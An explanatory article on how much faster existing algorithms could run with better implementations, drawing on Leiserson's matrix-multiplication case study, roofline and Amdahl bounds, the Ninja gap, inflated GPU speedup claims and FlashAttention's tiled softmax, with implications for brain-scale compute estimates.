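# How much faster existing algorithms could run on existing hardware, and what that means for brain-scale computing

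## What the software optimisation gap is and how it is measured

The software optimisation gap is how many times faster a known algorithm would run on the same computer if programmers put more engineering work into it. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture on making code fast, timed the multiplication of two square matrices (tables of numbers) with 4,096 rows each on a rented server with 18 processor cores. A short Python program took 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours, while a heavily engineered C program took 0.39 seconds.

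The gap is a ratio of two running times:

gap = running time of the given implementation ÷ running time of the best implementation

Both programs must run the same algorithm on the same hardware. An algorithm is a method, and an implementation is a particular program that follows it. The gap is about 53,000 for the Python program and would be 1 for code that nobody could improve. The denominator is uncertain because "best" only means the best that anybody has written so far. Leiserson's figures allow two checks on it. Intel's specialist-maintained maths library took 0.41 seconds, about the same as the best program. The calculation also takes 137 billion floating-point operations (FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications), and the server can perform at most 836 billion per second, so no program for this algorithm could finish in under 0.16 seconds. The Python program's true gap is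 therefore between 53,000 and 128,000.

A brain estimate is the FLOP per second (FLOP/s) sufficient to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Anyone who converts it into a number of computers has to assume how much of each computer's speed the software will use. Software that uses only a tenth of that speed needs ten times as many computers as software that uses all of it. Some brain estimates are also based on how much computing power existing programs use, and slow code makes those estimates higher.

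### Three gaps under one name

Published figures for the gap differ enormously, largely because people start and stop the comparison at different points.

**Naive code to expert code.** This comparison starts from the first version that works. *Chemora* (2014), a paper on software for solving physics equations, reports a measurement of the so-called Ninja performance gap. On one Intel processor, the best optimised code ran 24 times faster on average than "naively written C/C++ code". Leiserson's speedup of 53,000 is much larger, partly because it started from Python. But switching to C accounts for only a factor of 18, and the first C version was still almost 3,000 times slower than the final one. It used one core of 18, ran without the compiler's optimisations and read memory in an inconvenient order. The measured gap therefore depends on how naive the first version is. Matrix multiplication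 also benefits unusually well from optimisation, and Leiserson warns students not to expect gains of that size elsewhere.

**Professional code to expert code.** A competent programmer already uses good libraries and compiler settings, so less remains to gain. *Best practices for HPM-assisted performance engineering on modern multicore processors* (2012) compared ways of multiplying matrices in C++. Eigen3, a freely available library, reached 76% of the speed of Intel's hand-tuned routine, a gap of 1.3. The range is wider for less common chips. *Correlating Radio Astronomy Signals with Many-Core Hardware* (2017) puts the difference between high-level code and hand-written assembly (instructions written out one by one for a specific processor) at between a few percent and a factor of ten. The tenfold case was an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer, where the C++ compiler overlapped calculation with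 memory access poorly. On NVIDIA's graphics chips, the high-level language performed very well with some help from the programmer. This gap therefore depends on the quality of the tools for a given chip as well as on the programmer's skill.

**The gap between expert code and the hardware limit** is the speed that even the best code leaves unused. Leiserson's final program reached 42% of the server's maximum, which leaves a factor of 2.4. Large matrix products on recent AI chips come much closer to the limit. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested the matrix routines that NVIDIA supplies for its B200 chip. With the fastest routine chosen for each matrix shape, they reached 86.3% of a calculated limit, which leaves a factor of 1.16. The team's own routine then gained about 5% in speed.

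Only the naive-to-expert and professional-to-expert comparisons are software optimisation gaps in the strict sense, because both end at a program that exists. The distance from expert code to the hardware limit measures how much the expert code could still improve. The factors multiply, so 53,000 times 2.4 gives the 128,000 above, up to rounding.

### What a chip can do at most

A processor works in clock cycles, typically a few billion per second. Leiserson's server runs at 2.9 GHz, so one operation per cycle would give 2.9 billion FLOP/s. Its peak performance, the rate with every arithmetic unit busy in every cycle, is 288 times higher. The server has 18 cores that can work at the same time, and each core can perform 16 operations per cycle because its vector units apply one instruction to several numbers at once. A program that runs on one core and handles one number at a time loses the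 whole factor of 288 before any other loss. *The BioDynaMo Project* (2016) describes efforts to modernise simulation software, including brain simulation code written as a single sequence of steps. It adds that cores can also run several threads and start several instructions per cycle. As manufacturers add cores, single-core code leaves a larger share of the machine unused unless somebody rewrites it.

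Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, take parallelism much further. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, derive the peak from three numbers. The version of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip in its GB200 systems has 148 processing blocks, each of which performs 8,192 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, at up to 2.062 billion cycles per second:

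148 × 8,192 × 2.062 billion ≈ 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, or 2,500 TFLOP/s

Nearly all of this comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices in a single instruction. On the older H100 chip, each processing block performs 4,096 operations per cycle on its tensor cores, compared with 256 on its ordinary arithmetic units (for 32-bit numbers). Work that isn't matrix multiplication therefore has a maximum speed far below the advertised peak.

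Even tensor-core code usually cannot hold the peak for long, because the chip lowers its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz during a long matrix multiplication on an H100, while the peak figure assumes 1,830 MHz. The lower clock alone limits the program to 74% of peak. This is why Liu and colleagues calculated a separate limit for a chip at its power cap. At the cap, a program takes roughly as long as its total energy use divided by the permitted power, so moving data adds time even when it happens in the background. Their 86.3% is measured against this lower limit.

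The other constraint is memory. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) reports that fetching data from main memory takes more than 100 processor cycles. Chips reduce the delay with caches, which are small, fast memories next to the arithmetic units. The nearest cache responds in two or three cycles. But data must reach the cache first, and how fast it gets there is limited by the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between processor and memory. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second for the B200, which is essentially the GB200's chip in a different package. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so 4 trillion such numbers can arrive each second, while the chip could perform 2,500 trillion operations in that time. To keep the arithmetic units busy, each number would have to be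 used in about 600 operations.

### The roofline bound

The quantity that decides which constraint bites is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations that a program performs per byte moved from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, who use the name "operational intensity", combined it with the two hardware figures in one formula:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

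On a graph of speed against intensity, this bound rises and then runs flat, like a roof. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where the intensity equals the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. For the Blackwell chip, this is 2,500 trillion divided by 8 trillion, or about 312 operations per byte. Operations below this intensity are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

The table gives an example of each, using an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 16-bit numbers. The chip multiplies this matrix by another of the same size in the left column, and by a vector (a list of 8,192 numbers) in the right column.

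| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 trillion | 2 × 8,192² ≈ 134 million |
| Least possible data movement | 3 matrices ≈ 403 million bytes | 1 matrix ≈ 134 million bytes |
| Arithmetic intensity | about 2,730 | about 1 |
| Bandwidth × intensity | about 21,800 TFLOP/s | 8 TFLOP/s |
| Attainable speed | 2,500 TFLOP/s (compute-bound) | 8 TFLOP/s (memory-bound) |
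| Share of peak | 100% | 0.3% |
| Shortest possible time | 0.44 milliseconds | 0.017 milliseconds |

The two operations differ in how often they reuse data. In the matrix product, the chip uses each number from memory in 8,192 multiplications. In the matrix-vector product, it uses each number in only one multiplication and one addition.

Utilisation is the useful FLOP/s a program achieves divided by peak performance. The equivalent for a whole neural-network run is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Low utilisation on its own is weak evidence of bad code. No reprogramming could speed up a matrix-vector program with a utilisation of 0.3% as long as the matrix has to come from memory, so its software optimisation gap is 1. A matrix-matrix program with the same utilisation has a gap in the hundreds.

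Programs are also more likely than before to fall on the slope, where memory bandwidth limits their speed. Williams and colleagues calculated ridge points of 1.0 for a two-core AMD processor and 4.4 for its four-core successor, which had over four times the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth. The Blackwell figure of 312 is for 16-bit rather than 64-bit numbers, so the comparison is loose, but arithmetic speed has clearly grown faster than memory bandwidth.

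The same paper shows how missing optimisations lower the roof. The two-core AMD system had a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s. Code with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications could reach at most 8.8 billion. If it also used neither vector instructions nor overlap between instructions, the limit fell to 2.2 billion. Memory bandwidth fell from 15 billion bytes per second to 4.8 billion for a program that neither requested data ahead of time nor kept it in the memory attached to the processor using it. Programmers can use these limits to see which optimisation would help their code most.

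The roofline is an upper bound, and some algorithms cannot get near it. In pointer chasing, for example, a program reads an address from memory, goes to that address to find the next one, and repeats. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the arithmetic units and the memory connection are mostly idle. Algorithmica's *Programming Languages*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a range from about 10 million operations per second for this kind of work to 100 billion for linear algebra with vector instructions. For algorithms made of dependent steps, the distance to the roofline overstates the speedup that better software could achieve.

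Still, the distance to a hardware bound is more informative than the usual measure, speedup over an older program. Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise 235 pieces of neural-network code. For each result, they compared the speedup over a reference version in PyTorch, a popular programming library, with the remaining distance to a roofline bound. The two measures were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10). Some code ran ten times faster than the reference but was still more than ten times slower than the bound, so a large speedup may mostly reflect a slow starting point.

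### Amdahl's law

The roofline applies to one operation at a time, and real programs consist of many. Amdahl's law connects the two levels. If a part that takes up a share P of the running time becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − P) + P/s)

Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 20 of them on one operation. If an expert makes that operation 100 times faster, it takes 0.2 seconds. The other 80 seconds don't change, so the program finishes in 80.2 seconds, an overall speedup of about 1.25 times. Further work on the same operation could save at most another 0.2 seconds.

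The law limits the gains from parallel hardware, its original subject, just as severely. In the National Research Council's example, a program that can split 99% of its work perfectly across cores but has to do the last 1% in sequence runs at most 72 times faster on 256 cores than on one. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with larger machines tend to take on larger problems, and that if the parallel part grows with the problem while the sequential part does not, the speedup keeps improving. The Council accepted this for some software but doubted that most programs would avoid their sequential bottlenecks.

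A 100-fold gain on one kernel (a small program that carries out a single operation on a GPU) does not by itself show how much faster a whole application would run. That also depends on the kernel's share of the running time, which shrinks as the kernel gets faster.

### Where faster code ends and a better algorithm begins

The gap is defined for a fixed algorithm, so it covers only implementation gains, which are speedups from carrying out the same computation more efficiently, with the same result up to rounding. Algorithmic gains come from using a different method that needs less computation for the same goal. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, an article on computing after the end of transistor miniaturisation, also treats software and algorithms as separate sources of speed.

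Changing the order in which a program reads a matrix's entries is an implementation gain, because the additions and multiplications stay the same. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes the long search for algorithmic gains, which are methods that multiply large matrices in fewer steps than the textbook rule. People sometimes confuse the two. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a forum post, reports that three nested loops in Python took 130 to 140 seconds to multiply two matrices that the numerical library numpy multiplied in about 40 milliseconds, and credits much of the difference to algorithms. But numpy normally passes the job to another library that also follows the textbook rule and arranges the work to suit the processor's caches and vector units. The speedup of more than 3,000 times is therefore an implementation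 gain by the definition here.

Some cases sit closer to the line.

**Reordering a sum.** Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Compilers therefore keep the programmer's order by default. When Leiserson let the compiler reorder additions and use the newest vector instructions, the program ran nearly twice as fast. The result differs only by rounding, so the speedup counts as an implementation gain.

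**Lower numerical precision.** Shorter numbers take up less memory, and tensor cores process more of them per cycle. On large matrix products, Pedersen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10 for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, relative to NVIDIA's TF32, a trimmed version of 32-bit numbers. Shorter formats make the inputs less precise, and they raise the chip's peak speed along with the program's speed. It is cleaner to fix the number format before measuring the gap and to treat a change of format as a change of method. Lin and colleagues' benchmark is more lenient and allows code to calculate in a shorter format internally if its output stays within a tight error tolerance.

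**Switching to a parallel method.** The best algorithm for one core is often a poor choice for many cores. The National Research Council gives the example of sorting, where quicksort suits sequential machines and mergesort suits parallel ones. A programmer who switches from quicksort to mergesort to use more cores has changed the algorithm, so the speedup is not part of the original program's software optimisation gap.

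**Skipping zeros.** Multiplying by zero and adding the result changes nothing, so a program can skip those steps and produce the same answer. This passes the equal-results test for an implementation gain, but it is an algorithmic gain in that the program does less computation, by an amount that depends on the data. Hardware bounds often miss this gain. The bound that Lin and colleagues use depends on the sizes of the matrices but not their contents, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) warns that a bound which ignores zeros or reduced precision is too loose, so a program could beat its supposed minimum time. Utilisation can also mislead. If 90% of a matrix is zeros, a program that skips them all does a tenth of the operations, but it might take a fifth of the time because it has to jump around in memory to find the rest. Its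 FLOP/s would then halve even though it finishes five times faster.

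## How ordinary code loses speed

Leiserson timed ten versions of the matrix multiplication, from the slowest at nearly six hours to the fastest at 0.39 seconds, so the example shows how much time each kind of waste adds. The calculation consists of 68.7 billion steps, each with one multiplication and one addition. A core of the server can complete at most eight of these steps per clock cycle, or 0.125 cycles per step, while the Python program needs about 890 cycles per step.

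### One matrix product in ten versions

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Cumulative speedup | Share of peak | Core cycles per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Python | 21,042 | 1 | 0.001% | 890 |
| 2. Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% | 101 |
| 3. C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% | 49 |
| 4. Loops in a better order | 178 | 118 | 0.09% | 7.5 |
| 5. Compiler optimisation on | 54.6 | 385 | 0.3% | 2.3 |
| 6. All 18 cores | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% | 2.3 |
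| 7. Tiling | 1.79 | 11,772 | 9.2% | 1.4 |
| 8. Repeated division into quarters | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% | 1.0 |
| 9. Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% | 0.5 |
| 10. Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% | 0.3 |

The last column is calculated from the running times, the number of cores in use and the 2.9 GHz clock. *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top*, which Leiserson and six co-authors published in *Science* in 2020, uses the same example with different timings. Mytton's blog summary of the article, *Paper notes*, gives a speedup of 47 for C and 62,806 for the final version.

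Python loses most of its time to the interpreter, a program that reads each statement, works out what it means and carries it out. The interpreter repeats all of this for each of the 68.7 billion steps, although the statement never changes. Java also starts in an interpreter, but its runtime system counts how often each piece of code runs and translates the pieces that run most often into machine code, the instructions the processor executes directly. A C compiler translates the whole program before the program runs.

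The C program still takes 49 cycles per step, and it spends most of them waiting for memory. A processor fetches data in 64-byte blocks called cache lines, each of which holds eight of the program's numbers. The program stores its matrices row by row. Its innermost loop reads along a row of the first matrix, so it uses all eight numbers in each line. But it reads down a column of the second matrix, where consecutive entries are 4,096 numbers apart, so it fetches a whole line to use one number. The line has often left the cache by the time the program needs the other seven.

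Swapping the two inner loops makes the program read along rows everywhere. It does the same arithmetic but runs 6.5 times faster. The worst of the six possible loop orders goes down columns in two matrices at once and takes 3,057 seconds, 17 times as long as the best. In a cache simulator, 15.4% of accesses missed the last-level cache with the worst order, compared with 1.0% with the best.

Up to this point, the compiler had translated the code literally. Turning on its optimisation setting, which takes a few extra characters in the compile command, made it remove redundant instructions, and the running time fell by another factor of 3.25. The highest optimisation level was slightly slower than the one below it (55.6 seconds against 54.6).

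So far the program has used only one of the machine's 18 cores. In the dialect of C that Leiserson uses, a programmer can replace the keyword that starts a loop with one that lets all the loop's passes run at the same time. Doing this to the outermost loop made the program 18 times faster on 18 cores. The same change to the innermost loop made the program take 532 seconds, almost ten times as long as on a single core, because that loop starts nearly 17 million times, and each time the system has to hand out 4,096 tiny jobs and collect the results.

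Schardl (2024), in *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk*, a later presentation of the same example, gives a formula for when such a change pays off:

time on P cores ≈ (total work ÷ P) + a constant × (longest chain of steps that must follow one another)

Speed grows in proportion to the number of cores as long as the first term dominates. The rows of the result do not depend on each other, so the 18 cores have 4,096 independent jobs to share, and the chain is short in comparison. The total work must also stay close to that of the one-core program, which it does not when the innermost loop is parallel. Schardl warns that parallel programming is rarely as easy as in this example.

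Even with all cores busy, the program reached only 5.4% of peak, partly because it kept fetching the same data. To calculate one row of the result, which has 4,096 entries, it has to read the entire second matrix and accesses memory 16.8 million times. Calculating a block of 64 by 64 entries produces as many results with only 528,384 accesses, because each number fetched contributes to 64 results. Working through the matrices in such blocks is called tiling. Leiserson tried several block sizes. The program took 6.7 seconds with blocks of 4 by 4, was fastest with blocks of 32 by 32, at 1.7 seconds, and slowed down with larger ones.

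Tiling removed 95% of the last-level cache misses, by Schardl's count, but made the program only 1.7 times faster, so memory was evidently no longer the only limit on its speed.

A processor has several levels of cache, and ideally the program would use a different block size for each. Version 8 cuts the matrices into quarters, the quarters into quarters, and so on, so that each cache has a block size that suits it. This is still an implementation gain, since the number of multiplications and additions stays the same. Leiserson's first attempt split the matrices down to single numbers and took 94 seconds, because the program spent nearly all its time on the bookkeeping for the splits. Stopping at blocks of 32 by 32 reduced the time to 1.3 seconds.

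By now each core was completing about one step per cycle, so most of its arithmetic capacity was idle. By default, the compiler avoids the newest vector instructions because many machines lack them. Version 9 let the compiler use them and reorder additions. To gain the last factor of 1.8, Leiserson chose the vector instructions by hand, rearranged the matrices in memory beforehand and tested many variants.

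Memory bandwidth does not explain why the final program still leaves 58% of the server's peak unused. The three matrices take up about 400 million bytes, so moving each of them once in 0.39 seconds requires only about a billion bytes per second, which is a light load for a server. The roofline bound is therefore far above the program's speed. But Intel's library is no faster, so the remaining speed is probably hard to get.

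### The Ninja gap

The Ninja gap, the 24-fold average mentioned earlier, starts from much better code. Researchers measured it on eleven small programs from fields such as physics simulation, medical imaging, finance and databases, all with plenty of work that can run in parallel. They wrote each program in plain C or C++ without considering parallel hardware, then compared it with the fastest version they could produce. On a six-core Intel processor, the fastest versions ran 20 to 53 times as fast as the plain ones.

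The researchers then tried to close the gap with little effort, first by adding one-line hints that tell the compiler it may spread a loop across several cores or use vector instructions for it. Compilers often cannot work this out on their own, because they would have to prove that no pass through the loop changes data that another pass needs. With the hints, the average gap shrank to a factor of about 3 (they give 2.95 in one place and 3.5 in another).

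The rest required changes to the code itself. Tiling, the technique from Leiserson's seventh version, made the programs 1.6 times faster on average and up to 4.3 times faster. Another change was to rearrange the data. Programmers usually keep everything about one object together. In a program that prices financial options, for instance, they might store the share price, strike price and expiry date of the first option, then the same three numbers for the second. A vector instruction works best when the numbers it needs are next to each other, which here means separate lists of share prices, strike prices and dates. Vector instructions made the option-pricing benchmark only 1.1 times faster with the original layout, but 3.0 times faster with separate lists.

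For sorting and tree search, the researchers also had to change the method. The usual way to merge two sorted lists is to compare the first entry of each, take the smaller one and repeat, so every step depends on the one before. They replaced this with a merging network, a fixed pattern of comparisons that handles several entries at once. It ran 2.3 times faster despite doing more comparisons in total, because vector instructions can do them in parallel. This part of the speedup is an algorithmic gain. Most of the 24-fold gap is still a software optimisation gap, because tiling and data layout don't change the method, although the researchers call all of their code changes "algorithmic".

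After these changes, the compiled code was within a factor of 1.3 of the hand-tuned code on average. Sorting took 1.3 times as long as the best version, tree search about 1.55 times as long, and option pricing at most 1.1 times as long. So most of the gap on these tasks comes from a few well-known omissions, and the laborious hand-written instructions in expert code add comparatively little speed.

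The improvements also carried over to other hardware. On an Intel coprocessor with about 60 cores and much wider vector units, the same changes left a gap of a factor of 1.2. On an NVIDIA graphics chip, the code changes increased speed by an average factor of 3.8, more than on the ordinary processor, because code that doesn't use parallel hardware loses more speed on a chip that has more of it.

The figure of 1.3 may not hold for ordinary programmers, who would have to find the right changes first. The researchers wrote the "low-effort" versions themselves and knew exactly which changes the experts had made. The figure of 24 is probably too high for software in general, because the researchers selected programs with a lot of parallel work, which they expected to show large gaps.

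### Why the two figures differ so much

Leiserson's speedup of 53,000 is larger than the Ninja gap of 24 partly because it is measured from a slower starting program. Python accounts for a factor of 18, and the first C program's loop order and missing compiler optimisation account for another factor of 21. A reasonably careful C programmer would have started at version 5, and the speedup from there to the final version is 138.

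Leiserson's server had 18 cores and the Ninja gap processor had six. Dividing each speedup by the number of cores leaves a factor of about 8 for the matrix product and 4 for the Ninja benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the processors also differ in other ways, but figures that started out more than 2,000-fold apart are now within a factor of two.

The choice of task probably explains much of the remainder. Several of the Ninja benchmarks have a much lower arithmetic intensity than matrix multiplication. The fluid simulation, for example, does little arithmetic to update each grid point from its neighbours, so memory bandwidth soon limits its speed, however good the vector code is.

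The starting language matters most when the program does simple arithmetic in long loops. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a blog post from the developers of a faster Python system, calls Python "completely unsuited" to the task and warns of "very exaggerated results". Few Python programmers would write these loops for real work, because they can call a library such as numpy. But large speedups do occur in working software. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports that rewriting a company's recommendation program in C cut its response time by a factor of about 100, from about a second to under 10 milliseconds, although a rewrite can also change more than the language.

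### How weak baselines inflate the gap

Weak baselines distorted many of scientists' early reports that their programs ran 10 to 1,000 times faster on graphics processors than on ordinary processors (CPUs). In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested these claims by running 14 kernels on a four-core Intel processor and an NVIDIA GTX280 graphics card. They tuned the code for both or used the best existing version.

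The hardware alone makes a 100-fold difference implausible. The graphics card had 3 to 9 times the peak arithmetic speed of the Intel chip, depending on the mix of operations, and about 4.4 times its memory bandwidth. In the tests, the card was 2.5 times faster on average. The table compares some of the published speedups with the new measurements.

| Task | Earlier claim | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
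| Fluid simulation | 114 | 5 |
| Option pricing by random sampling | 50 | 1.8 |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Histogram | 40 | 1.8 |

Only one kernel, which detects collisions between objects, ran more than ten times faster on the graphics card than on the Intel chip. It used the card's special circuits for looking up image textures. Sorting and a physics solver ran faster on the Intel chip.

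The researchers all worked for Intel, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. They also list other reasons for the discrepancy, such as earlier comparisons between a powerful graphics card and a laptop processor. But they left out the time it takes to copy data to the graphics card, and this omission favoured NVIDIA. The fluid simulation also offers a check that does not depend on their programming. Memory bandwidth limits this program on both chips, so with good code on each side the speedup should be close to the bandwidth ratio of 4.4. They measured a speedup of 5. The original claim of 114 is about 23 times higher, which is roughly the average Ninja gap. Most of the graphics card's reported advantage therefore probably came from poorly optimised CPU code.

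*Software Performance Engineering* (Ding, Leiserson and colleagues), a report on an August 2025 research seminar, includes a recent example. In a talk there, David Bader described a system for finding patterns in large networks, such as maps of the connections between neurons. It completed a search in 38 seconds that took NetworkX, a popular Python library, more than 16,000 seconds, which is over 400 times as long. The system's best speedup over other parallel programs was 66 times. Both speedups come partly from a new search algorithm, so neither measures the gain from better implementation alone.

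At the same seminar, Hannah Bast compared databases that store the same kind of data and answer queries in the same standard language. Their speeds differ by many orders of magnitude, often contradicting their makers' claims. She half-jokingly explained that academics can't program, open-source developers missed their algorithms lectures, and companies eventually stop doing research.

Leiserson's own example has attracted a similar objection. In *I rather like my corduroy bellbottom trousers…*, a discussion on the forum of the programming language Julia, one participant calculated that the C version in the *Science* article must have taken about nine minutes. A naive Julia program took 18 seconds on the participant's laptop. The comparison is loose because the machines were different, but two small changes in Leiserson's lecture cut the C program's running time from 19 minutes to under one,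 which supports the objection.

Applying a published speedup to another program requires knowing how much slower the original program was than the best available version, and many papers don't report that.

### Why slow code persists

If simple changes often bring large speedups, one might expect programmers to have made them already. For many programs, though, the effort would not have been worth it. The total time a program costs can be written as

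total time = programming time + number of runs × running time

Suppose an engineer needs 80 hours to turn the Python program into the 0.39-second version. Each run then saves 5.8 hours, so after 14 runs the work has saved more time than it took. The last step, from 0.70 to 0.39 seconds, saves only 0.31 seconds per run. If it took half of the 80 hours, it would need about 460,000 runs to save that much time. An hour of an engineer's time also costs far more than an hour on a server, so breaking even in money takes more runs in both cases. Slow code is the sensible choice for a program that somebody will use only a few times, and AI systems that write fast code change this only to the extent that they make the programming cheaper.

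Popular languages make the same trade-off. Hennessey (2020) describes modern scripting languages as "Efficient for programmers but not for execution". Leiserson lists about a dozen properties that programmers may value more than speed, including correctness, security against failure and ease of maintenance, and says they can give up performance to gain these. Tuned code is usually longer and harder to change. Version 3 of the matrix program needs three short nested loops, while tiling for just two levels of cache takes nine.

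For decades, programmers could also rely on new hardware to make their programs faster. Apple sold a computer with a 1 MHz processor for $1,395 in 1977 and one with a 1.8 GHz processor for $1,499 in 2004. With clock speeds rising by 25% to 30% a year, a program became twice as fast about every three years without any changes to its code. An engineer who spent a year doubling a program's speed got that speedup only a little sooner than new hardware would have provided it.

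Software makers used much of this speed for new features. Windows grew from 4–5 million lines of code in 1993 to 50 million in its 2003 server version, according to the National Research Council's report on computing performance. The Linux distribution Debian grew from 59 million to 283 million lines between 2000 and 2007. Users still found that these systems started faster and performed better overall, so they had little reason to complain.

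Large programs also build on existing ones, and the losses multiply, so a program can become very slow even if every programmer involved made reasonable choices. In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Neil Thompson give the example of a developer who needs software to recognise a spoken "yes" or "no". The quickest way to write it is to take a program that recognises thousands of words and ignore all the other answers. If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a purpose-built solution, a program with twenty layers of them runs at 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the possible speed. These figures are illustrative, and some of the waste is algorithmic, because the general program does calculations that a simpler one would avoid.

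Clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2004, and new chips have since gained speed mainly through more cores and wider vector units. The best versions of programs gained much more from this hardware than the naive versions did, so the Ninja gap grew from an average of 7 on a two-core Intel processor to about 25 on a six-core one two generations later.

Rapid changes in hardware make tuning a riskier investment. Hand-written vector instructions for one processor may not run at all on an older model, and may leave half of a newer one idle. The best block size changes with the cache. A company that sells software for many kinds of computer therefore has to maintain several versions or settle for code that runs acceptably everywhere. The Ninja gap results suggest a compromise, since changes to data layout and memory access stayed useful from one chip to the next, and the compiler could handle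 the rest.

Companies also don't know in advance what they will gain. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that improvements from software, algorithms and hardware design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. The *Spectrum* article by three of its authors adds that few programmers have the necessary training and that a firm may learn the benefit only after paying for most of the work. Some companies wait until they have no choice. At the 2025 seminar, Jon Bentley described six months with a team whose product had more than ten million lines of code, written by several hundred developers over decades. The product earned $300 million a year, and the company stood to lose that revenue within months unless the team made the system faster.

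Optimisation is more worthwhile for a program that runs all day on thousands of machines. A 1% improvement saves dozens of machines, and the programming time hardly matters in comparison. A guest article in IEEE Spectrum names Google and Amazon as companies that already invest in performance for this reason. The room for speedup should therefore be smallest in code whose owners pay the largest computing bills, and largest in code that few people run, such as a research group's own simulation.

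## Attention kernels: one neural-network operation optimised over four chip generations

Attention shows how small the gap can get when speed is worth a lot of money. Nearly all large language models depend on this operation, and specialists have rewritten its GPU code for each new generation of NVIDIA chips since 2022.

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attention lets each token take in information from the others. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value, which typically have 64 or 128 entries each. Attention then takes three steps:

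1. Multiply each query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives a score for every pair of tokens.
2. Turn each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The formula for this is softmax, which divides e^score by the sum of e^score over all tokens.
3. Use the weights to average the values.

In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V:

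S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), output = PV

The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so 8,192 tokens produce 67 million of them. A model also repeats the calculation in several "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

### Why the straightforward version is slow

The obvious program uses one kernel per step. The first kernel writes the table of scores to the GPU's main memory, the second reads it and writes a table of weights, and the third reads the weights. With 8,192 tokens, 128 entries per list and 16-bit numbers, each table takes up 134 million bytes, while the inputs and output together take up only 8 million.

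One head performs 34 billion operations and moves about 545 million bytes, so its arithmetic intensity is 63 operations per byte. NVIDIA's A100 chip has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of up to 2 trillion bytes per second, which puts its ridge point at 156 operations per byte. The program is therefore memory-bound, and the roofline formula limits it to at most 40% of peak. If it moved only the inputs and the output, its intensity would be about 4,100, far above the ridge point.

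*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presented a kernel that never writes either table to main memory. It uses tiling, as in Leiserson's matrix product, with tiles small enough to fit in the A100's on-chip memory. That memory is about ten times faster than main memory but holds only 192 kilobytes per processing block. The kernel loads a tile of queries and a tile of keys and values, calculates their scores, uses the scores to update the output, and then discards them.

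The difficulty is softmax, because each weight depends on all the scores in its row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials, since e^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Subtracting it doesn't change the weights, but it means the program seems to need the whole row before it can start.

### Softmax in pieces

FlashAttention solves this with three running totals for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted total of the values (o). For each new tile with scores s and values v, it calculates

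- m_new = the larger of m_old and the largest s in the tile
- ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + the sum of e^(s − m_new)
- o_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × o_old + the sum of e^(s − m_new) × v

The factor e^(m_old − m_new) corrects the old totals, which the kernel calculated with the previous maximum. After the last tile, the output is o ÷ ℓ.

Suppose a query has the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile holds two values.

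| | After tile 1 (scores 1, 2) | After tile 2 (scores 4, 3) | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Correction factor | none | e^(2 − 4) = 0.135 | none |
| ℓ | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | 0.135 × 1.368 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.553 | 1.553 |
| o | 10 × 0.368 + 20 × 1 = 23.68 | 0.135 × 23.68 + 30 × 1 + 40 × 0.368 = 47.92 | 47.92 |
| Output | | 47.92 ÷ 1.553 = 30.86 | 30.86 |

The result is exact apart from rounding, and the kernel never needs more than one tile of scores at a time.

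Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the model's error would change with each number in the calculation. This pass needs the weights again, so the standard program keeps the whole table. FlashAttention stores only the final m and ℓ for each row and recalculates the weights from the queries and keys, one tile at a time. In a test with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, an early language model, FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than the standard program but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 billion bytes and the combined running time of both passes from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

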